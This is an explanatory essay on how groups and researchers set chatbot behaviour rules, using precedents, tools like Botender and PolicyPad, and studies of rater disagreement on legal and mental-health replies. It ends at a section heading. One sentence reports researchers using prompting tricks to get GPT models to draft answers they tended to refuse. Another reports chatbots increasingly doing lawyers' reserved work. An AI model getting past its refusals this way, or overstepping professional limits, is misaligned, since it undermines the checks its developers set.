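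In the sidebar, a member can generate the reply again, continue the conversation as the user, or start a new one. Nobody else sees these experiments, because Feng and colleagues wanted members to pursue their own concerns and try difficult cases without the group influencing them. A member who finds a worrying reply can flag it, which makes a link to the scenario glow orange in the shared document. Anyone can "spotlight" a linked scenario to show everyone the whole conversation.

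The group can then rewrite the spotlighted reply together. When they save their version, a second model proposes a rule that would push future replies towards it, and the group can accept or ignore the proposal. Some of Botender's participants had asked for something like this so they could type in the reply the bot should have given. For the moved shift, Owen might replace the cowboy's joke with "That sounds exhausting, sorry", and the model might propose a rule about showing sympathy when members complain about their jobs. This quickly turns an agreed reply into a rule, but it doesn't help the group agree on the reply if, for example, Ruth would rather keep the joke.

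When the group saves a version of the policy, PolicyPad generates a new reply for every scenario, and members can compare it with the replies under earlier versions. Botender reruns its cases before a member saves an edit, so the member can abandon a bad edit before it becomes part of the proposal. PolicyPad also has a "drafting block" where people can write experimental text that the others can read but the model ignores. Feng and colleagues describe members flagging replies and discussing them live instead of voting on cases. That probably works well for three people in the same session, but someone who missed it would see which replies the others had flagged, not how many had agreed.

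### Using saved cases as precedents

All three systems use cases to improve a written rule. A group could also use past cases to decide new ones directly. A past case used this way, together with its judgement, is called a precedent.

Chen and Zhang (2023), in *Case Law Grounding*, turned this idea into a procedure and tested it. When a new case arrives, software finds the most similar past cases using embeddings, which represent each text as a list of numbers so that texts with similar meanings are close together. A person or a language model then marks which of these past cases apply as precedents. The most common decision among the precedents becomes the decision in the new case. The precedent closest to the new case breaks any tie.

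In an invented example, a member of the cowboy's server writes, "My landlord's put the rent up again. I'm going to lose it." The software finds five saved cases in which the cowboy replied, and Kit marks three as precedents. The group disliked the cowboy in two of these, the moved shift and a failed driving test, and liked him in the third, a lost match. Because the precedents are two to one against him, the cowboy doesn't reply.

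Chen and Zhang tested the procedure on two tasks. In one, 35 Reddit users decided whether comments on forums they frequented should be removed. In the other, 60 crowd workers rated the toxicity of posts from 1 to 5. Some participants worked from written guidelines, and others from the 15 most similar past cases. A decision about a comment counted as accurate if it matched what the forum's moderators had done, and a toxicity rating counted as accurate if it matched the average rating from earlier raters with similar experience of toxic content.

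The two tasks covered three forums and two kinds of rater, five groups in all. Precedents improved people's accuracy in four of these groups by 16.0 to 23.3 percentage points. A language model doing the same work improved by 20.8 to 32.9 points in the same four groups. In the fifth, r/AmItheAsshole, where people ask whether they behaved badly in a personal conflict, neither the people nor the model improved by a statistically significant amount.

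These are big effects, but some samples were tiny. The largest gain among people, 23.3 points, came from the forum r/Coronavirus, where participants judged a single batch of ten comments. Chen and Zhang aimed for three people per batch under each condition. If they reached that target, the gain amounts to seven judgements out of 30. People using precedents also had more information, because they saw how the group had decided similar cases, while people using guidelines saw no past decisions. It would be useful to know how well guidelines work after someone revises them to fit the same past cases.

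After marking the precedents, participants also gave their own decisions and were free to ignore the precedents. In the four groups that had improved, these free decisions were not significantly more accurate than decisions based on guidelines. The gain apparently came from making the precedents binding rather than from reading similar cases. When precedents were binding, participants chose which past cases applied, and the decisions in those cases determined the outcome. The pattern was reversed in r/AmItheAsshole, where free decisions were 20.0 points more accurate than guideline-based ones. Chen and Zhang suggest that its moderators' leniency in ambiguous cases may explain the difference, but they don't have enough data to tell.

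They could not run this comparison with the language model, a preview version of GPT-4 Turbo, because the precedents would not all fit in one prompt. Current models accept much longer prompts, so the experiment would now be easy.

A small group might not need 15 similar cases. Chen and Zhang recalculated the results as if participants had seen only the closest 1, 3, 5 or 10. Accuracy levelled off at about three cases for one group of toxicity raters and about five for r/Coronavirus, but was still improving at ten for r/Games. The results were erratic with only one or three cases. The cowboy's group saved about ten cases for each task it finished, which may be enough for some tasks if the cases resemble what members post.

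### Why precedents still need rules

The procedure doesn't define what makes two cases alike. Suppose a member writes, "Third time this week our raid leader has moved my slot. I could honestly scream." The wording is almost the same as in the moved shift case, so the software would list that case near the top. But the raid leader is a member of the server, which is a decisive difference under Owen's reading of the rule. Owen can mark the moved shift case as not applying, but the procedure has no step for recording his reason, so the next person has to notice the difference again.

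In *Alignment as Jurisprudence*, a 2025 law journal article, Caputo argues that this is a general problem with relying on cases alone. He takes from the legal scholar Cass Sunstein the point that any two cases are alike and different in countless ways, so people need a principle to tell which similarities matter. In the case-repository method, experts choose which detail to vary, and Caputo objects that this builds in their view of what is relevant and leaves out everyone else's.

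A rule alone won't settle every new situation, even if its writers add more words. Caputo illustrates this with the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart's example of a rule that bans vehicles from a park. The word "vehicles" gets its meaning from the things people have agreed it covers. Principles such as "be fair" are even vaguer, so a developer that trains a model on them leaves much of the interpretation to the model.

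Caputo therefore proposes combining the two. People would first choose principles, and a language model would generate borderline cases for each one. People would then decide whether each case is a proper application of the principle, and could write down why. The model would use their decisions as fixed points to reason from. Some cases should set two principles against each other, so the decisions also show which principle matters more. He wants the people to come from varied backgrounds because the range of their examples helps show what a principle covers.

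This is close to what Botender does with a single server's rules, except that Caputo would also train the model on the results. His argument is theoretical, and he notes that after writing the article he began working with the University of Washington researchers who developed the case-based approach. Chen and Zhang's experiments support half of his argument, since past decisions clearly added something that guidelines lacked. Chen and Zhang did not test rules and precedents together but, like Caputo, they expect the two to complement each other.

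### What a precedent can do for a divided group

Chen and Zhang's procedure assumes that each past case has one correct decision. For the toxicity ratings, they rounded the group's average to a whole number. If three people rate a post 1 and three rate it 5, the correct answer becomes 3, which nobody chose. The high accuracy figures therefore show that precedents can reproduce a group's official or average answer, but not that the members would have accepted that answer.

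Treating a majority as the group's decision can also distort later cases. Suppose six friends voted on three precedents, disliking the cowboy's reply by 4–2 in each of the first two and all liking it in the third. Counting each precedent once gives two to one against the cowboy, but counting individual votes gives ten to eight in his favor. Neither method is obviously right, but a group that has kept only "good" or "bad" for each case can't discover that the methods conflict, so it would be safer to keep the full vote.

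A 3–3 case can serve as a warning, even though it can't decide anything by itself. Venire sends a comment to a panel of moderators when it predicts a split, and a Discord group could do something similar without training a model. If the saved cases most like a new message had divided the group, the bot could stay silent and leave the message to the members. Nobody seems to have tested this, and it would depend on the software finding cases that are similar in the ways that matter.

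Some agreements are also narrower than a rule but still useful. Sunstein calls agreement on an outcome but not on the reasons for it "incompletely theorized", and Caputo thinks such agreements are among the most valuable things cases can provide. Owen and Kit have one about the moved shift. They can use that case to decide about the rent increase and argue about the wording later.

Ruth doesn't share that agreement, so the case can bind her only if she accepts how the group decided. Courts work like this, and Caputo quotes the legal scholar P. S. Atiyah's observation that precedent sometimes makes judges follow decisions they disagree with. But a thumbs down in Botender is only an opinion, and two of them don't amount to a ruling. The friends would have to decide explicitly that the cowboy will ignore complaints about work, perhaps by deploying Owen's narrower trigger. Ruth could go along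 with that without changing her vote on the case. If two new members joined and liked the joke as much as she does, the vote would become 3–2 in her favour, and the group would have good reason to reopen the question.

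## What do people disagree about when they review the same responses?

Ruth, Owen and Kit disagreed about what counts as anger in one reply and whether a joke suits someone having a bad week. People reviewing responses to legal and medical questions have also disagreed about how much risk to accept and whether a chatbot should answer at all. Knowing the cause of a disagreement helps because asking the user a follow-up question can settle some disputes, while others need a decision by the group.

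### Twenty legal experts and 33 questions

The legal workshops behind the case-repository method are the most detailed study of such disagreements. *(A)I Am Not a Lawyer, But* (Cheong, Xia and colleagues, 2024) describes seven Zoom sessions held in August 2023 with 12 attorneys, four law faculty members, three law students and a legal researcher. One of the 33 seed questions came from someone who had let a man stay in their apartment as a favour. He now wouldn't leave, and he hit them when they asked for money he owed.

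Each session used 20 of the questions, chosen at random, and seven ways a chatbot might respond. From least to most forthcoming, these were a content warning, a refusal, a sympathetic refusal, a list of relevant laws, help working through the question, help working through possible outcomes, and recommended actions. The GPT models of the time tended to refuse the last two, so the researchers used prompting tricks to help draft more specific examples. Each expert picked a few questions, chose suitable responses or wrote their own, and listed what had influenced them. The group then discussed their choices for about half an hour.

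Cheong and colleagues sorted the experts' considerations into 25 "dimensions" in four groups:

| Group | What the experts considered | Example |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The user | Who and where they are, what they can afford, what they intend | Advice to travel abroad is useless to someone who can't |
| The question | The facts, the law and the kind of answer wanted | Someone who could be deported has more at stake |
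| The AI system | Accuracy, awareness of context, confidentiality, accountability, bias | A court could order the company to hand over the chat |
| The effects | Consequences for the user and for other people | Advice about a harassment case could hurt the victim again |

The experts agreed most about the extremes. Nobody chose the content warning, few chose recommended actions, and most were comfortable with a chatbot giving factual legal information. Cheong and colleagues scored each expert by the most forthcoming response they chose for each question, from 0 for the content warning to 6 for recommended actions. Thirteen of the 20 experts averaged between 3.5 and 4.5, close to "help working through the question". Two averaged 1, meaning they chose a refusal every time, and two averaged 6.

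One of the two who averaged 6 was an attorney who later warned that detailed questioning would start to "make the AI become your lawyer". One of the two who refused every time thought chatbots could help with lawyers' screening interviews. Both spoke after making their choices and may have changed their minds, but their general remarks would have been a poor guide to those choices.

These scores are weak evidence that the experts disagreed about any particular reply. Nineteen experts worked on two questions each and one worked on four, so there were only 42 sets of choices for 33 questions. Some of the spread must come from differences between the questions. The discussions are more useful because they show what the experts were arguing about.

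### Unclear terms

Most of the debate was about where legal information ends and legal opinion begins. Several experts said that a chatbot gives an opinion when it applies the law to the user's own situation, recommends a step or predicts who would win. By that definition, it could say that drunk driving is illegal in Washington State, but not whether someone who fell asleep in the driver's seat of a parked car after drinking had broken that law.

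Even this line is hard to draw, because a chatbot already uses judgement when it asks for more facts and picks out the laws that fit them. Courts have struggled with it too. In 1966, a Connecticut court found that a man had crossed the line by publishing a booklet about trusts and taxes.

This disagreement is largely about wording, and a definition with examples would settle much of it. Texas courts already give their staff such examples. Staff may explain how to file a small claims action, but not whether it would be better than a civil one. A group of lawyers using PolicyPad wrote a similar rule that the model should answer "what can I do" questions and leave "what should I do" questions to a lawyer.

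Clear definitions can produce good agreement even on difficult subjects. In *AI Chatbot Suicide Risk Detection and Response* (2026), clinicians used a structured rubric to judge how chatbots responded to people who might be suicidal. Their reliability was about 0.77, where 1 is perfect agreement. But people using a rubric only come to agree on whether a reply meets a standard. Two clinicians could agree that a chatbot failed to direct someone to a human and still disagree about how soon it should have done so.

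### Missing facts about the user

The person with the unwanted guest doesn't say which state they live in, and the law on leases varies by state. Two reviewers could disagree about a reply only because they imagined different states. A psychiatrist interviewed for *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback in Mental Health* (Jafari, Rust and colleagues, 2026) described the same problem with patients: "I might imagine a different person than you do."

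Facts about the user can change a judgement a lot. Kempermann, Raveenthiran and colleagues (2025), in *Safe for Whom?*, collected answers from three leading chatbots to questions about health and money, then had another model rate how safe the answers were. The answers scored about 5 out of 7, or "safe", when the model had no information about the user. When the researchers told it that the user was highly vulnerable, for example because of low income, isolation or chronic illness, the same answers scored about 3, or "somewhat unsafe". People might not change their ratings by as much as the model did.

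The obvious remedy is for the chatbot to ask the user for more information. The legal experts discussed this idea more than any other and compared it to a lawyer's first meeting with a new client to find out what the problem really is. One PolicyPad group wrote a rule that the model should require the user's jurisdiction before giving a full answer.

However, some of the 2023 experts worried that a chatbot's questions would draw out personal details, since a conversation with a chatbot would normally lack the legal protection of one with a lawyer. More details may also not be enough to close the safety gap. When Kempermann and colleagues added up to five facts about the user to the original question, the gap at best narrowed, even when professionals had chosen the facts. They didn't test follow-up questions, so a chatbot that asks for the details it needs might do better.

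### Tone

A member of the research lab in Botender's field study told Kuo and colleagues that the test cases had revealed a disagreement about whether the bot should be more playful or more direct. A local setting can often resolve this. For example, the lab could ask for direct answers in a help channel and jokes everywhere else.

Two other groups resolved their doubts by reading the bot's replies. On a gaming server, someone proposed a task that mentioned religion, a controversial topic for some members. The bot handled the topic appropriately in the example cases, so the group agreed to use the task. The friends considering the "gaslighting" bot liked the idea less after reading its replies. Each story comes from a single member, however, so some of the others may have remained unconvinced.

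Mental health experts using PolicyPad considered empathy essential, while legal experts considered it undesirable. The two groups don't have to agree, because a therapy chatbot and a legal chatbot can have different rules. The mental health experts also disagreed among themselves. Some wanted the model to keep its replies generic until it had assessed the user, while others wanted its empathy to match the distress the user expressed. This dispute was harder to settle with separate rules, because both views were about the same early replies to the same person.

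Disagreements about style are also common in ordinary chatbot use. In *Diverging Preferences*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) examined two datasets in which several people had compared the same pairs of responses. They sorted samples of the disagreements into ten causes, sometimes assigning more than one to a disagreement. Response length contributed to 38% of the disagreements in one dataset and 44% in the other, and an unclear request contributed to about a fifth in each. Many requests were everyday ones, such as a recipe for refried beans in the style of "Jabberwocky", so the proportions would probably differ for legal or medical questions. If people disagree only about how long they like their answers, the group doesn't need a common rule, because each user can choose.

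### How much risk to accept

Jafari and colleagues had three psychiatrists rate the same 360 chatbot responses to invented mental health questions. The psychiatrists first spent 90 minutes practising with the rating scales and discussing their differences. They then scored each response from 1 to 5 on eight factors, including empathy, correctness and potential harm.

The raters agreed poorly on every factor. Their intraclass correlation ranged from 0.09 to 0.30, and researchers usually call anything below 0.40 poor. This measure is roughly the share of the variation in scores that comes from real differences between the responses. It falls when the responses are all of similar quality, so it can make raters look further apart than they are. On average, each score was only about half a point from the middle of the three.

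The psychiatrists disagreed most about responses on suicide, self-harm, hallucinations and delusions, and least about responses on ADHD. The gap between suicide and ADHD was statistically significant but small, at 0.14 points on the five-point scale.

The interviews help explain the scores. One psychiatrist first checked whether a response could hurt someone, and generally passed those that avoided active harm. Another thought a "safe" response could fail by being so cold that the person closed the chat and never tried again. A brief, formal referral to a crisis line might satisfy the first and worry the second, even if they agreed on every word of the rubric.

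Better evidence about how often people give up after a cold reply could narrow this disagreement, although the effects of a reply may take months to appear. But evidence can't show how many abandoned chats are worth accepting to avoid one dangerous answer. The operator of a crisis line can choose a level of caution to suit its callers. Jafari and colleagues point out that nobody can know in advance whether a general-purpose chatbot's next user will be curious or in danger, so a single local setting won't work there. Somebody has to either choose a level of risk for everyone or send the most disputed kinds of conversation to a person.

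### Whether a chatbot should do the job at all

PolicyPad's sessions began with suggested guidelines, including one that the policy should draw on real professional practice. Lawyers in two of the four legal groups objected. One wanted to remove it because lawyers' rules of professional responsibility don't apply to non-lawyers. In the other group, a lawyer pointed out that the model "cannot even begin to suggest answers" if those rules do apply.

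The legal experts then split over whether the model should suggest actions to the user. Some thought it irresponsible for a model to draw any conclusion about which legal action to take. Others didn't mind, because an AI system isn't bound in the way a lawyer is. An attorney in the 2023 workshops had used much the same fact to argue the opposite, saying that because a chatbot doesn't face the accountability that lawyers do, its uncontrolled advice amounts to practising law without a licence. The lawyers using PolicyPad broadly agreed that the model shouldn't act like a lawyer, but they still disagreed about whether it could suggest an action.

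Feng and colleagues present the split as new and say that the 2023 experts had unanimously opposed recommending actions. The claim of unanimity is inconsistent with the published scores, which imply that at least three of the 20 experts chose recommended actions for at least one question.

Mental health experts similarly disagreed about whether the model should act like a therapist. Some groups concluded that it could do so temporarily for people facing a long wait for professional help.

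*Auditing Chatbots for Incursion into Professional Legal Practice* (2026) tested 23 models on situations based on the legal boundary between information, which anyone may offer, and advice, which only lawyers may give. Popular chatbots increasingly did work that courts reserve for lawyers, and they recommended seeing a lawyer less often. Chatbots have since moved past the limit that most of the 2023 experts wanted, whether or not that limit was right.

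The quality of the advice also matters. In *Evaluating the Role of Large Language Models in Legal Practice in India* (2025), evaluators scored legal advice from GPT-4, already an old model by then, above every other answer in the comparison, although some wanted more procedural detail. Better answers weaken one of the main objections from 2023, when a New York lawyer had recently been punished for citing cases that ChatGPT invented. They don't resolve the objections about confidentiality and who pays when advice goes wrong, which need changes in the law or in the companies' terms.

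### Where discussion stops helping

Discussion will probably clear up an unclear term or reveal a missing fact, but it is much less likely to resolve disagreements about acceptable risk or the proper role of an AI system. The psychiatrists agreed least on "boundaries and ethical disclaimers", meaning how clearly a response acknowledged the chatbot's limits. One gave 332 of the 360 responses a 2 because they wanted an explicit reminder that the user was talking to an AI and not a professional. Another was satisfied if the response suggested professional help and didn't claim to be therapy.

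Part of this disagreement is about wording. If the rubric had said whether a reminder was necessary, the psychiatrists' scores would probably have been much closer, but they would still have disagreed about whether chatbots ought to give one. Jafari and colleagues doubt that more discussion would help, because each psychiatrist had a coherent view and no test could show which was correct. They also worry that long discussion would lead the psychiatrists to conform instead of judging independently. This is plausible, but they didn't ask the psychiatrists to discuss their final scores and try again, and three people is a very small sample.

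Feng and colleagues are more hopeful, and suggest giving a divided group new cases about the exact point in dispute. Experts who disagree about whether a chatbot should act like a therapist might agree that it can teach a breathing exercise and that it shouldn't treat trauma. They would then have less to disagree about, though probably still something.

The group needs to make a collective decision about the disagreements that remain. The University of Washington team that ran the legal workshops accepts that some preferences can't be reconciled, but argues that people can still recognise a decision as valid if the process was legitimate and represented their opinions. For example, the three psychiatrists could vote to require the reminder, and all of them could then apply the rule in the same way, including the one who thinks it unnecessary.

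## What does group review add to rating responses one by one?

The three psychiatrists could not hold that vote because they rated the responses separately. Developers collect many human ratings this way and use them to train or test models.

Raters and members of a review group both react to concrete responses, but raters usually can't see one another's judgements or reasons. They have to apply the instructions as written, even if they think the instructions are the problem. The people running the study then often combine the scores into an average or a majority label, which hides any disagreement.

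A rating study can keep every score instead of averaging them, and Botender's counters hide a 4–2 split just as an average would. The remaining differences are that group members can hear each other's reasons and change the rule.

### How an average hides a split

Suppose six friends rate two of the cowboy's replies from 1 (unacceptable) to 5 (ideal):

| The cowboy replies to | Scores | Mean | Standard deviation | Pairs who differ |
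| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A lost match | 3, 3, 3, 3, 3, 3 | 3 | 0 | 0 of 15 |
| The moved shift | 1, 1, 1, 5, 5, 5 | 3 | 2 | 9 of 15 |

Everyone finds the first reply mediocre, so a funnier joke might fix it. Half the friends love the second reply and half can't stand it, and a slightly different joke probably wouldn't change their opinions. Someone who sees only the average ratings would treat the two replies the same.

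The most lenient psychiatrist gave 170 responses a 4 for "boundaries and ethical disclaimers", and the strictest gave 163 of those responses a 2. Averaging the two scores gives a 3, which neither psychiatrist thought was right. Jafari and colleagues argue that averaging is a policy choice because it creates a standard that no psychiatrist holds.

Adding raters can make the average score more reliable without resolving the disagreement. Across all eight factors, reliability was 0.27 for a single psychiatrist's scores and 0.53 for the average of all three. By the standard formula, the average of ten psychiatrists who disagreed just as much would reach 0.79, which researchers would call excellent. No psychiatrist would have changed their mind, and the figure would mean only that another ten psychiatrists would probably produce a similar average.

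The fix is to keep the individual scores and report their spread, using the standard deviation for ratings on a scale or vote entropy for a two-way vote.

### What large rating studies have found

In *DICES Dataset*, Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues (2023) had 123 people in the United States judge the safety of a chatbot's last reply in each of 350 conversations, in which other people had tried to provoke the chatbot. After removing 19 careless raters, they had 104 judgements of every conversation, compared with the three to five that most rating tasks collect.

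*The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (2024) recruited 1,500 people, including samples matched to the British and American censuses, and linked each rating to a profile of the rater. It can therefore show that different kinds of people like different things. But it can't show that two people disagree about the same response, because only one person rated the responses to each prompt.

Complete agreement seems to be fairly rare. In *Evaluating Language Models in Realistic Conversational Contexts* (2026), five people independently labelled each turn of a conversation, and all five agreed on about a quarter of the turns. A language model making a two-way judgement matched the people's verdict 93% of the time when they were unanimous, but about 76% of the time when the most common label had only two of the five votes. An automated rater is therefore least dependable on the responses people disagree about,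 which are the ones a group most needs to discuss.

The Community Alignment project found that raters may also agree because they have too little to choose from. Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2025), in *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, surveyed 15,000 people in nationally representative samples from the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. Each person saw 20 everyday prompts from a set of 60 and picked a favourite from four responses to each. One was the default answer from Meta's Llama 3.3 model. The researchers chose the other three to express two opposing values and a position in between. For most prompts, the opposing values were either traditional and secular, or security and self-expression.

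People's choices varied widely in every country. The researchers then gave the same prompts to 21 language models, and nearly all their English answers leaned towards secular values and self-expression. Only 41% of the people's scores fell in the region the models covered.

If someone writes "I'm struggling with a loss" and all four candidate responses are secular, a rater who would have preferred one about faith can't show that preference. When the models generated four responses independently, on average only 15% of sets included at least one response with traditional values. Asking a model to write all four together, so that they "represent diverse values", raised this to 60%.

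Zhang and colleagues used this technique to build their dataset, in which 3,603 people made 233,319 comparisons. At least ten people judged each of 2,582 prompts, so their disagreements are visible, and people explained 44% of the choices in writing. However, a rater could prefer the response about faith and still consider the secular one appropriate. The dataset is therefore good evidence that tastes differ, but much weaker evidence about how often people find a response unacceptable.

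A Botender case has only one reply, so members have even less to compare. But a member who dislikes the reply can describe a better one in the discussion thread.

### When ratings lead to a new rule

In OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025), ratings led to changes in the company's written rules, the Model Spec. About 1,000 people in 19 countries each reviewed 5 to 20 prompts for which the ideal behaviour was debatable. For each prompt, they ranked four responses, explained their ranking and wrote their own criteria. One response came from GPT-4o, and OpenAI generated the other three to cover different opinions people might realistically hold.

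OpenAI had GPT-5 Thinking rank the same responses according to the Spec, then compared its rankings with those of the participants, who didn't comment on the Spec itself. The rankings agreed about 80% of the time. Agreement was high on honesty, fairness and objectivity. Disagreement was concentrated in political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories.

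An average agreement of 80% could arise in different ways. Everyone might agree with the Spec on four-fifths of the prompts and reject it on the rest, in which case the Spec needs correcting on those prompts. Or four-fifths of the people might agree with it on every prompt while the other fifth always objects, in which case changing it to suit that fifth would upset everyone else. Because the gaps clustered by topic, the second explanation can't fully explain the average, but both could be partly true.

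OpenAI tried two ways of turning the gaps into proposals. In one, a researcher drafted changes from the rankings and reasons, and a model checked whether the participants' reasons supported them. In the other, a model drafted the changes and tested which ones brought the Spec's rankings closer to the participants'. The researcher inferred from one conversation that people would want the AI system to notice indirect signs of suicidal intent. The automated version missed this preference.

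Some proposals were clarifications, where people agreed with the Spec's intended meaning but its wording allowed another reading. Others would have changed a principle. This is similar to the distinction between wording and case-level disagreements, except that here the public's views were compared with a document. OpenAI adopted some proposals, postponed others and rejected the rest, partly because of risks that individual rankings couldn't reveal, such as large-scale political manipulation.

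The participants had no further role after submitting their answers. OpenAI acknowledges that it didn't check its final proposals with them, so it may have misread what they wanted. It also focused on preferences the crowd shared and left disagreements within the crowd for later research. By contrast, on the cowboy's server, Owen can read a new trigger before it goes live and say if it isn't what he meant.

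### Can scores reveal the cause of a split?

If Owen and Kit each give the moved-shift reply a 1 and Ruth gives it a 5, the scores hide the difference between Owen and Kit, just as thumbs up and down did.

With enough scores from each person, software can recover part of the explanation. Oesterling, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability*, had a language model mark features of the DICES conversations, such as "model: changing the subject". They then fitted short rules that reproduced each rater's labels, and compared these with rules fitted to a safety expert's labels.

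Three patterns stood out among the raters who were stricter than the expert. Some marked a conversation as unsafe when the user had said something harmful, even if the chatbot replied safely. Some thought it wasn't enough for the chatbot to change the subject. Others objected when it asked follow-up questions about a harmful topic. Oesterling and colleagues attribute the first pattern to raters misunderstanding the task and the other two to unclear instructions.

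The researchers also compared groups of raters. In one conversation, a user argued that the Earth is flat and surrounded by a wall of ice. The chatbot answered kindly and moved on to Mount Everest. Millennials tended to call this response unsafe, while older raters were more likely to accept it.

This is a useful advance, but somebody still has to interpret the fitted rules. A rater who marks a polite reply to a hateful user as unsafe may have misread the task, or may have understood it and believed that the chatbot should have confronted the user. The label would be the same in both cases, and the quickest way to find out which is true would be to ask the rater. The method also used 350 labels from every rater, more than twice the number of cases the cowboy's group saved.

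Oesterling and colleagues prefer not to rely on asking people how they made a decision, because people often can't report this accurately. This is also a fair objection to group discussion. Owen may have disliked the joke instantly and thought of his narrow reading of "angry" only when Kit asked him to explain. But if he stands by that reading, the group can still use it to improve the rule.

### Telling uncertainty from dispute

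In Chen and Zhang's *Judgment Sieve*, a procedure for handling ambiguous items differently from disputed ones, each rater marks a range of acceptable scores instead of a single score. A wide range means the rater is unsure, while ranges in different places on the scale mean the raters disagree.

On a scale from 0 to 1, suppose each of *n* raters gives a range from $l_i$ to $u_i$. Ambiguity is the average width:

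$$M_a = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i}(u_i - l_i)$$

Disagreement depends on how much the ranges overlap. Let $O_{ij}$ be the share of rater *i*'s range that rater *j*'s range covers. Wide ranges overlap a lot by chance, so the formula subtracts the width of *j*'s range:

$$M_d = -\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i}\sum_{j \neq i}\left[O_{ij} - (u_j - l_j)\right]$$

A positive result means less overlap than chance would produce, and a negative result means more. Here are two replies that Ruth and Owen might rate:

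| | Ruth's range | Owen's range | Mean of midpoints | Ambiguity | Disagreement |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Both sure, but opposed | 0.7–0.9 | 0.1–0.3 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Both unsure | 0.2–0.8 | 0.2–0.8 | 0.5 | 0.6 | −0.4 |

Both replies again have the same mean. The ranges show that Ruth and Owen should discuss the first reply and probably need more information to judge the second. But the ranges still don't show whether Ruth and Owen disagree about the rule or about the joke.

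The experiment was small, with 50 items per task and about five raters per item in each condition, so the reductions of 11% to 26% for the "top tenth" of items come from five word pairs and five comments. Extreme items also tend to look less extreme when new people rate them, even if nothing else has changed. But this would have happened under both remedies, and only extra context significantly reduced ambiguity in the most ambiguous items, while only the new guidelines significantly reduced disagreement in the most disputed ones. The remedies therefore seem to have had a real effect, though its size is uncertain.

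New raters, who hadn't taken part in discussing the disputed items, applied the guidelines to all the items, and there was no significant improvement. This was a demanding test because they had only the wording, without the arguments behind it. Some guidelines were narrow, such as one saying that statements about "policies not people" aren't toxic. Another said that condescending statements are likely to be toxic, which leaves people to argue about what is condescending.

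### Which disagreements discussion resolves

Schaekermann, Goh and colleagues (2018), in *Resolvable vs. Irresolvable Disagreement*, studied what happens when raters talk to each other. They recruited 316 crowd workers for two tasks. One was to decide whether an Amazon review was sarcastic, and the other was to decide, using an official definition, whether a sentence stated that a person had lived or died in a particular place.

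The workers first labelled items alone. Software then put them in groups of three, with one dissenter per item, for two rounds of text chat. Afterwards each worker privately labelled the item again or marked it "irresolvable". Some workers dropped out, which left 308 discussions with two or three people each.

Groups were less likely to agree when members blamed the dispute on a subjective case, a fuzzy definition or contradictory evidence. The odds of agreement were about a ninth as high when everyone in a group called the case subjective as when nobody did. For each of the other two causes, they were about a quarter as high.

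The result for fuzzy definitions is surprising, because discussion seems like a good way to clear up an unclear term. One likely reason is that these workers could argue about what "sarcastic" meant but had no definition they could edit. Workers on the other task reported that consulting an official definition helped them agree. Owen and Kit can write their own definition, so they should have a better chance of agreeing. Another possible reason is that the workers named the causes of disagreement after the discussion, so some may have blamed the definition because they had failed to agree.

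In a second result, workers judging 25 sentences with known answers became more accurate after a discussion. Workers who could see who agreed or disagreed with them but couldn't talk didn't improve significantly, and neither did workers who only reconsidered their answers. These two comparison groups had only 26 and 24 workers. Still, the experiment suggests that people may need to hear each other's reasons, and that a count of thumbs-up and thumbs-down votes can't replace Botender's discussion thread.

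Agreement at the end of a discussion doesn't prove that everyone was persuaded. Schaekermann and colleagues found that groups were more likely to agree when one member wrote much more than another. When two people faced one dissenter, the group adopted the majority's label about half the time, which the researchers take as a sign that people weren't just following the majority. But the other half includes groups that never agreed, so dissenters may not have won over the others very often.

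### What rating does better

Ratings record what people think before anyone has influenced them. Once Ruth has read Owen's explanation, her vote partly reflects his view, and the group can't recover the vote she would have cast alone. PolicyCraft preserves some independence by hiding the other votes from each member until they have voted.

Rating can also include far more people than group review. Fifteen thousand people in five countries can't hold a useful discussion, and many people who would rate a few responses wouldn't join a debate. About 22% of Schaekermann and colleagues' workers left before the end of an afternoon, even with a bonus for finishing.

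You need a large sample to estimate how common a disagreement is. If two of six randomly chosen users object to a reply, the share of all users who object could plausibly be from 10% to 70%. If a third of 104 randomly chosen users object, the plausible range is about 25% to 43%. These ranges assume a random sample, and volunteers rarely form one. The cowboy's friends don't need an estimate, because they are the people the bot serves. A company with millions of users does need one, and it can't get one from six users, however thoughtful their discussion is.

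### Rating first, then discussing

The two methods fit together well. A group could use them in this order:

1. Everyone judges each case privately, giving a range or an "unsure" option and a one-line reason.
2. The group looks at the spread. It leaves cases on which people confidently agree, adds context to those where most people are unsure, and discusses those where people are sure but opposed.
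3. In the discussion, members work out whether they read the rule differently or want different outcomes. They then edit the rule or decide on the outcome.
4. Everyone judges the cases again in private, and the group keeps both sets of scores. If possible, a few people who missed the discussion try out the new wording.

The private ratings matter because people aren't always good at guessing which cases will be divisive. In a study by Schaekermann and colleagues, workers predicted disagreement no better than chance on the sarcasm task and only somewhat better on the other.

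Researchers have tested parts of this procedure. Chen and Zhang came closest to testing all of it, but they simulated the step of sending each item to the right remedy, and their items were word pairs and online comments. Schaekermann and colleagues selected disputed items for discussion, but their workers had no rule to revise. Neither experiment shows whether the full procedure would help a group judge a chatbot's replies better than rating or discussion alone.

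Some researchers already use a version of group review. In *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (2025), three people rated how demanding test questions were, then met to discuss any question on which their scores differed by two or more points. Some differences came from gaps in knowledge or from culture, and others from misread words. A few raters couldn't explain their own scores, possibly because they had been tired. A group should therefore check for simple mistakes before debating values. The raters continued until they reached a consensus, which makes sense for rating difficulty but could force a false agreement about the cowboy.

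Language models were an unreliable substitute for expert discussion in a preliminary study for *Experts Rise Where LLMs Disagree* (2026), although using them would be cheaper. The models simulated a discussion between two experts, starting from the labels the experts had given separately. The simulation reached the experts' actual consensus only about half the time, and telling the models to adopt the experts' personas didn't make it more accurate.

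## What do cases add to writing rules?

A group can also argue about a rule without discussing example responses, as committees usually do. This is quicker and directly produces the text the AI system will follow. If cases are worth the extra work, groups that use them should write better rules, or at least rules that more of their members support. Two experiments have tested this, one with students and the other with lawyers and mental health experts.

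### Two classes write their own AI policies

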